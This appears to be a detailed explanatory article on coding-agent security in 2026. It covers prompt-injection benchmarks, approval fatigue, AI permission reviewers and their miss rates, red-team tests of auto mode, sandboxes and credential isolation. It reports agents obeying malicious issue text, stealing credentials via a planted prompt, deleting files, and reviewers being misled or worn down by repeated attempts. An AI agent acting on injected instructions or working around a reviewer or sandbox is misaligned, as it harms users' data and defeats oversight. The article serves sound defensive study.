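The problem is older than AI agents, and ordinary programming tools still have it. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-64811* lists a flaw in IntelliJ IDEA, a conventional code editor, that allowed code to run before the user had trusted the project. Agents probably make the problem more common because they add new settings files, hooks and connections to outside tools, any of which the harness might load too early.

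Even when a trust prompt works perfectly, the user has to make one decision about everything in the folder, and may have downloaded the folder to find out what is in it.

### How agents handle malicious issue requests

An outsider may not need a flaw in the harness if the agent will run harmful commands on request. Many software projects let anyone file an issue (a public bug report or change request), and developers increasingly hand these issues to agents. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests what happens when an issue contains malicious instructions.

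The researchers started with six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, and built 696 malicious variants. The variants covered four categories of attack and six ways of delivering the instructions, such as a comment on the issue or an attached PDF, with further small alterations. The researchers ran every variant through six combinations of agent (Cursor, Claude Code or Codex Desktop) and model (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6).

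In Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, an overall attack success rate of 66.5%.

Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the agents' own software. The GPT models were broadly vulnerable, while Sonnet 4.6 was more selective and tended to block actions with serious consequences. The agent software would be expected to block few actions if it evaluates commands mainly by their text. Installing a package or editing a configuration file is normal when fixing an issue, and the command looks much the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it.

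The 66.5% does not estimate how often real agents fall for real issues. All 4,176 runs are based on six original issues, and variants of one issue are likely to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Promptfoo also notes that the study used a single developer prompt and particular versions of each product, and warns against reading the results as a ranking of companies. The models tested are also no longer the newest, since by July 2026 Claude Code could run Sonnet 5 and Codex could run GPT-5.6 Sol. The study better supports the conclusion that an agent's software adds little protection when its model fails to refuse.

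Promptfoo recommends that an approval prompt show the actual command, its destination, the files it will affect and where the request came from. That would help a user notice that a stranger's comment had led to an installation. But for a command like `npm test`, the harness often cannot list the affected files or the destination until the code has run.

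## How reliably do people and AI reviewers catch a dangerous action?

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it and can judge what it describes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of it too. OpenAI's reviewer model also approves about 99% of the requests it gets, so a high rate doesn't require a bored human reviewer. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate alone, but it is still weak, because people may reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

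### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency, after too many prompts, to approve actions without checking them. The effect predates AI agents. Research on security warnings, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

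Developers do exercise judgement when they have time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about permissions depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. Time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems stop treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, which is a reason not to offer "don't ask again" after a run of quick approvals.

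*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer, because each referral uses up some of that person's attention.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people miss dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

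The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers refused.

By those figures, a second check by a person would have added little. The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

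The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

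Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Developers would probably look harder at a command aimed at their own database, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and the study does not report a false alarm rate.

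People did much better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

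The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is probably due largely to the study design. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert. Approvals also varied greatly by action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible choices rather than lapses.

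Yan also tested rules that users set in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Users who set these rules blocked less than users who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan assigned some of the later recruits to this group without randomising, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

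Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

### How Claude Code's reviewer reaches a decision

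Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete some of them. Anthropic describes what happens next in auto mode:

1. The harness applies its fixed rules. None of them covers the deletion, so it goes to the reviewer.
2. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point, which keeps the cost down.
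3. If the filter flags the action, the model takes a slower second look at the same material and reasons before it answers. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible, so the reviewer should block it.
4. The harness returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

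The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results and the agent's own prose. It removes the prose because the agent could otherwise persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed.

The reviewer does not see tool results, because they can contain text written by strangers. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer never receives the file. It only has to detect that the user did not ask to send the passwords anywhere. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction.

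The reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the transcript, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to follow. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the reviewer can also make an action harder to judge. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that identifier through a proper search or guessed it.

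### The March 2026 error rates

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published results for the fast filter alone and for the full process. A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a dangerous action that it lets through.

| Test set | Fast filter only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% false positives | 0.4% false positives |
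| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second look applies only to actions that the filter has flagged. It reduces false alarms by releasing harmless actions, but it also releases some dangerous ones and can't catch any that the filter missed. The filter had flagged more than half of the overeager actions that got through, and the second look released them. Anthropic accepted these extra misses because the filter alone would block about one harmless action in twelve.

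The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because the actions came from real sessions, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate for synthetic leaks is more precise, but that test was less natural.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without causing bigger problems elsewhere.

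At launch, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement on running without any prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. This is consistent with the August announcement that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, because that comparison was with typical users and paid testers, not careful reviewers.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, has a narrower scope. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it handles only requests that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, such as a request to run a command outside the sandbox.

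In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 720 actions needed approval, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have faced 720 prompts.

Auto-review is a Codex agent, and OpenAI made the opposite choice to Anthropic about what its reviewer should see. Auto-review receives a shortened transcript that includes tool results and the reviewed agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, but text written by a stranger can also reach it.

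Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. On synthetic prompt injections, it caught 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to deny.

These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% and 5.7%, because each company wrote its own test cases and decided for itself what counted as dangerous. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since the model could make its request sound innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

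### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved auto mode's reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the reviewer now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on the withheld attacks matters most because it shows that Anthropic had not just patched the examples it was given. The 7% is a poor guide to the miss rate in everyday use, since Apollo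 designed the attacks to find weak points.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open when a reviewer should step in. The reviewer can block a risky change when the agent writes it, before anyone knows whether it will do harm, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, when there are fewer chances left to block it.

For the second outside test, also commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs built 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. The scenarios contained hidden instructions meant to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal login details.

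| Agent and model | No approval checks | With the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | None of 720 attempts succeeded |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% of attacks succeeded | 5.83% of attacks succeeded |

The zero is mostly due to the models themselves. Claude resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost none left to stop. The Codex row is better evidence of what a reviewer adds, because Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

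Two features of the test limit how far the result generalizes. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models under test, as a determined attacker would. It also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

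AI reviewers did much worse in a November 2026 study of ordinary requests with no attacker. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded every action that went beyond the permitted targets. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of these out-of-scope actions, the reviewer in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%.

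The reviewers often had no way to know that an action was out of scope. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, when the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. The benchmark omits such information by design, so the rates don't describe normal work.

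Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which component the agent could touch, and gave the reviewers the same recorded actions.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Same, with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | Same, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
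| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, which is unusual because making a reviewer stricter normally reduces one kind and increases the other. A stronger model did not achieve this. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

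Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the sentences came from the answer key, and real users would have to think of the limits themselves.

The study also found that, in a common test procedure with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not read earlier tool results and 4% when they could. A cancellation includes only a number, so reviewers need the output of an earlier search to see who owns the job. Anthropic withholds tool results because they may contain hostile text. The study planted no such text, so it doesn't show that Anthropic chose wrongly.

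Giving reviewers more text does not help when the danger is in code that a command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that reviewers working from text alone mostly treated a harmful command and its harmless counterpart the same way.

### Repeated attempts

A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions can still let one through if an agent keeps trying. If an agent makes five attempts and the reviewer misses each with an independent probability of 11%, the miss rate from the tester study, the chance that it blocks all five is 0.89⁵, or about 56%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 44%.

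Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same command will usually get the same verdict, so five tries may be little better than one. The reviewer also sees the earlier tool calls, and a run of blocked attempts could make the next one look more suspicious. But an agent that reads the reason for a refusal may change its approach, and an attacker who tests against the same product first can choose an attempt known to pass, which raises the chance of success on the first try far above 11%.

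Repeated attempts make an injection more likely to get past the model itself. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the chance of at least one success rose to 5–6%. An attacker would find that rate worthwhile. Independent attempts at exactly 0.1% would have given 9.5%, so the simple formula overstates the risk here, though the 0.1% is rounded and the comparison is rough.

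Limits on repeated denials end such a series early. Claude Code stops after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and asks the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. In the example above, stopping after three attempts lowers the chance of a miss from 44% to about 30%, but the limits can't prevent a dangerous action that is approved on the first attempt.

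In Claude Code, the decision then goes back to a person. People did badly in the tester study, but a user who learns that the reviewer has just blocked the agent three times at least has a reason to look closely. Codex lets the user approve a specific denied action for one retry, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

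### When the harmful request comes from the user

Reviewers judge an action partly by whether the user wanted it, so an attacker who can insert a harmful request into the user's own message can make the harmful action look wanted. This attacker is stronger than the one considered so far, who could not change what the user asked for.

During a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work from a colleague. One step in the prompt had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

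Auto mode did not launch until March, so the exercise tested the model's own judgement and not the reviewer's. Anthropic nevertheless applies the lesson to both. When the user types the instruction, the action does not conflict with the user's apparent wishes, and a human contractor would have done the same. *Ajar* (2026) supports this for the reviewer, since auto mode allowed every call in its tests when the instruction was in the user's message.

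Anthropic has since added rules that a user's request cannot override. By August, the reviewer was instructed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That should help in a case like this one, provided the reviewer recognises what the command does. In Anthropic's view, the only reliable defence is one that works regardless of intent, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

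### Willison's objection and the developers' reply

When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because they are not deterministic, so the same input can get a different answer. Yang and colleagues recorded Claude Code's reviewer judging the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times. It approved 13, then 10, then 16.

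Willison also objected to the default policy's exception for packages that a project already lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the policy would allow a compromised new release. Such an attack, through the LiteLLM package, had come to light the same morning.

The developers reply that the alternative to an AI reviewer is a tired person. Cat Wu of Anthropic argued that for the main categories of risk, including prompt injection, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". Willison accepted in August that auto mode beats asking people to approve actions all day, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also doubted that any version could stop a malicious package whose documentation tells developers to run a second malicious package before the tests, which looks like a normal set-up step to a reviewer.

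The two sides are partly answering different questions. For accidents, the average user is the right comparison, and a reviewer that catches several times as many is a clear improvement even if its verdicts vary. A good average is less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI concede that they do not expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

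Anthropic's security team seems closer to Willison's view than the company's announcement was. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a working attack on auto mode that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic. Each step of the attack looked harmless. Anthropic closed the report, explaining that the reviewer is a best-effort convenience feature and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network traffic.

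## How does a sandbox limit what an agent's commands can reach?

Operating-system isolation works because a program can't open a file or connect to the network by itself. It has to send the kernel, the core of the operating system, a request known as a system call. The harness sets limits before a command starts, and the kernel applies them to every system call the command makes. When an agent runs `npm test`, the limits therefore apply to every file the tests try to open. Anthropic says the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

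The limits also apply to child processes, the programs that a command starts. The kernel passes the limits on to each one, and the new program can't remove them. Otherwise a malicious test could escape by starting a second program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists malicious packages and compromised build scripts among the threats that these inherited limits contain. The harness doesn't have to predict what that code will do.

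### Files, processes and the network

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts a command with its own view of the machine. The view can make a folder read-only or leave it out, in which case the command can't open the files in it. The command also gets its own list of running processes, which hides the user's other programs. On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. Seatbelt checks each request against a written profile and refuses those the profile doesn't allow, rather than building a separate view.

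A system-call filter blocks certain kinds of request. Claude Code can use Linux's filter, seccomp, to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without this block, a program outside the sandbox may carry out requests sent through a socket by a program inside. According to Anthropic, a command that can reach the socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively has access to the whole machine.

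In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested site's name against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new site. In auto mode, the agent submits the command with a list of the sites it needs, the reviewer model judges the command and the sites together, and the permission ends when the command does.

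Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a program that can read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, can send them to a stranger. Without file limits, a program can alter something that later runs outside the sandbox, and so gain network access. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, Git hooks and shell start-up files, even inside the project folder. A user can't exempt one of these files without switching off the file limits completely.

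### What must fail before a program gets out

Seatbelt and bubblewrap are process sandboxes, so the restricted program still makes system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. One serious flaw in that kernel can be enough for the program to escape the sandbox.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It handles most system calls and passes only a narrow set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw that those few requests can reach.

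A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor provides the hardware and keeps this guest system separate from the host. To reach the host, a program that takes over the guest's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor or a service that connects the two systems, such as folder sharing.

| Type of isolation | What must fail | Delay at start | Effort to set up |
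|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The machine's own kernel | Very short | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| gVisor container | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | Starting a container | Medium to high for a container the user runs |
| Virtual machine | The guest's kernel, then the hypervisor | Starting an operating system | High |

The effort ratings come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, which rates containers as a whole, not gVisor specifically. Anthropic calls the slowdown from its process sandbox minimal but gives no measurements for any of the three.

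A permissive setting can defeat any of these sandboxes, even if the sandbox itself has no flaw. For example, if the user shares a folder with a virtual machine and allows it to write there, a program inside can delete the folder's contents without escaping the virtual machine.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation in each of three products. Willison often complains that sandbox makers document their sandboxes too poorly to earn trust, but he praised Anthropic's account of its isolation methods.

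The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer. The container's files last for one session, and the lack of a lasting workspace limits what Claude can do. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and customers from one another.

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs the developer's files and tools to be of much use. Its process sandbox lets commands read many files outside the project but write only inside it, and commands need approval to reach any network site. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, though Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it counted. This figure doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue.

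Claude Code's sandbox has large gaps by default. It is off until the user turns it on, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids that. It covers only shell commands; Claude's own tools for files and web pages follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, or with a separate package that applies the same sandbox to the whole program.

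Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When one fails inside it, Claude may ask to retry it outside. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt with a notice that the command will run unsandboxed, and in auto mode the reviewer decides. But a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. A user who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` has therefore also agreed to run the tests unsandboxed whenever Claude retries them that way. A strict setting turns these retries off.

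Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for general office work, initially used a full virtual machine. Anthropic reasoned that Cowork's users often can't judge a shell command, so the boundary should not depend on their approval. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. Users could share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

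At first the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside it could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive injection nor a tired user could get a command run on the host. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine fails, and only commands fail, with a message that the workspace is unavailable.

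Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs. That seems right for code, but less clearly so for the other tools. File edits and page requests now depend on permission checks in Cowork's own software, where the hypervisor used to stand behind them. By Anthropic's own account, established tools such as hypervisors had held up well and the failures came from software it had written around them. (After that account appeared, TechRadar reported that researchers had broken out of Cowork's local virtual machine through a flaw in Linux.)

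Cowork is moving away from the local design. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026. Existing desktop installations can still run local sessions, but on the Pro and Max plans Anthropic limits these to tasks started before October 6, 2026.

### The Codex sandbox

Codex, unlike Claude Code, turns its local sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux and has its own sandbox on Windows. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows.

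Codex makes the project's whole `.git` folder read-only, along with the folders that hold Codex's own settings. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`. The Codex rule is simpler, but committing writes to `.git`, so even a routine commit should need permission to leave the sandbox.

Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To limit them to certain sites, the user also has to turn on the network proxy, which is off by default. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

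OpenAI has also introduced permission profiles, which combine file rules and network rules under one name. A user can choose a profile to suit the task. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of denying access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

### A policy for one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a private project's dependencies, run its tests and open a pull request. The user could set the following limits, based on controls in both products.

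| Stage | Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Read the project and the programming tools, but nothing else in the user's home folder | A package's set-up code reads the user's keys or other projects |
| Install | Write to the project and to a temporary package store, but not to Git hooks, agent settings or start-up files | A package leaves behind code that later runs outside the sandbox |
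| Install | Connect only to the site that supplies the packages | Set-up code sends the project to a stranger's server |
| Test | Use the same files, with no network | Tests, or the packages they load, send out what they read |
| Pull request | Connect only to a proxy that can push one branch to one repository | The agent publishes the code elsewhere or overwrites another branch |
| Pull request | Wait until a person has read the changes | Private data leaves inside a permitted file |

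The limits change from stage to stage because a single policy for the whole job would have to allow access to the package site and the code host while the tests ran. Codex's cloud version already makes one such change. It installs dependencies with network access, then by default disconnects the network before the agent starts.

Claude Code users have to configure the setting in the first row themselves, because the sandbox by default lets commands read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name the files or deny access to the whole home folder.

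The last row depends on a person because the sandbox doesn't track what a file contains. If the agent had copied a private inventory over a harmless report, the file limits would treat the report as they did before. The limits also don't affect what goes to the model's provider. Anthropic says the files Claude reads go to its servers, or to another provider the user has chosen, with or without a sandbox.

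### Keeping credentials outside

A program can't steal a password or access token that never enters the sandbox. The agent may still need such a credential, for instance to push code, so the harness has to let the agent use the credential without holding it.

Claude Code's web version uses a Git proxy to keep the real GitHub token out of the sandbox. The sandbox contains only a limited credential that works with the proxy. When the agent pushes a branch, the proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the push goes to the branch set for the session. It then attaches the GitHub token and forwards the request. A malicious package in the sandbox could copy the limited credential, but not the token.

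The local version of Claude Code offers a more general method called masking. Commands receive a placeholder instead of the token, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to sites the user has approved. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so the user must turn on an experimental feature. Masking is easy to misconfigure. If the user doesn't specify which sites should receive the token, the proxy supplies it to every allowed site. When masking part of a file, Claude Code uses a pattern to find the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default.

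Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach and removes secrets after the set-up stage. This works for a password the agent needs only to install private packages, but not for one it needs later.

Code inside the sandbox can still misuse a credential through the proxy while the session lasts. This is a version of Hardy's confused deputy, since the proxy has authority that the code lacks and acts on the code's requests. The remedy is to limit that authority. An attacker can do far less harm with a token that can push to one branch for an hour than with one that controls every repository for a year. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for one session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own login.

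A container does not protect credentials stored inside it. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's sandbox and relies on a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

### Changes the user can undo

An agent that can edit a project inside a sandbox can also damage or delete the project's files. In the user reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, agents deleted files that they were allowed to change. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

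YoloFS, introduced in a paper at the SOSP 2026 conference on operating systems, is a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS stores a new copy elsewhere and shows the agent that copy under the old name. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the real file in place. A journal records each step, and after every command YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can apply the changes to the real files or discard them.

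Git offers something similar, but it doesn't cover files outside the repository or files the user has set it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary folder.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, worked on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. One command, presented as a code formatter, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in 8 tasks, but accepted the changes as a normal part of the job in the other 3, including one where a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS kept the real files intact in all 11 tasks, so a user who read the list of changes could still have rejected the harmful ones.

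The 8 successes are encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to notice. A list of several thousand changed files after a real installation would be much harder for the agent and the user to check.

YoloFS also reduces prompts. Work inside the project needs no approval, and YoloFS prompts the user only when a command touches a path outside the project that no rule covers. The command pauses until the user answers. Bubblewrap can't do this, because it fixes the command's view of the files when the command starts. Since the prompt is about a file rather than a command, the user's answer still applies if the agent later reaches the same file in another way.

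| 112 routine file tasks | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS here, so YoloFS's advantage over an ordinary sandbox is that it can undo damage, not that it asks fewer questions. The test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so these figures don't measure whether people would answer sensibly. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the normal filesystem except for 3.5 extra seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files.

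Restoring files can't recall data that has already left the machine, such as the private inventory if a package sends it to a stranger. YoloFS therefore asks before a command reads an unfamiliar path, such as the folder with the user's SSH keys. But commands can read the project freely and YoloFS doesn't control the network, so the user still needs network limits to keep the project's contents from leaving. The user also needs these limits to prevent other outside effects that YoloFS can't undo, such as a sent email or a deleted cloud database.

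### What a sandbox costs

Someone has to choose each of the sandbox's limits. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox requires extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to a system security policy. A company that wants the sandbox on every machine has to set several options together, or Claude Code may still run commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that developers can add file paths and sites to some company lists unless an administrator locks those lists.

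A sandbox also blocks some legitimate work. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database tools can't connect because they don't use the proxy. On macOS, Git can't connect over SSH, and some command-line tools written in Go reject secure connections. The usual fix is to let the tool run outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. If the tool runs a script from the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it with that access.

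Sandboxes that didn't suit the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports in the YoloFS study. They blocked builds and test suites, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox led some users to turn it off. An overly strict sandbox can therefore give no protection. Codex's design also slows work, because it often tries a command inside the sandbox, fails, asks the user and runs it again. Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task in the routine file tests, compared with 1.1 for Claude Code with YoloFS.

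Stronger isolation can also reduce what a company's security team can monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single running program and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. By September 2026, Harmonic Security found that Anthropic's Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use, covered Cowork, but that the audit log still did not.

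## What can still get out of a working sandbox?

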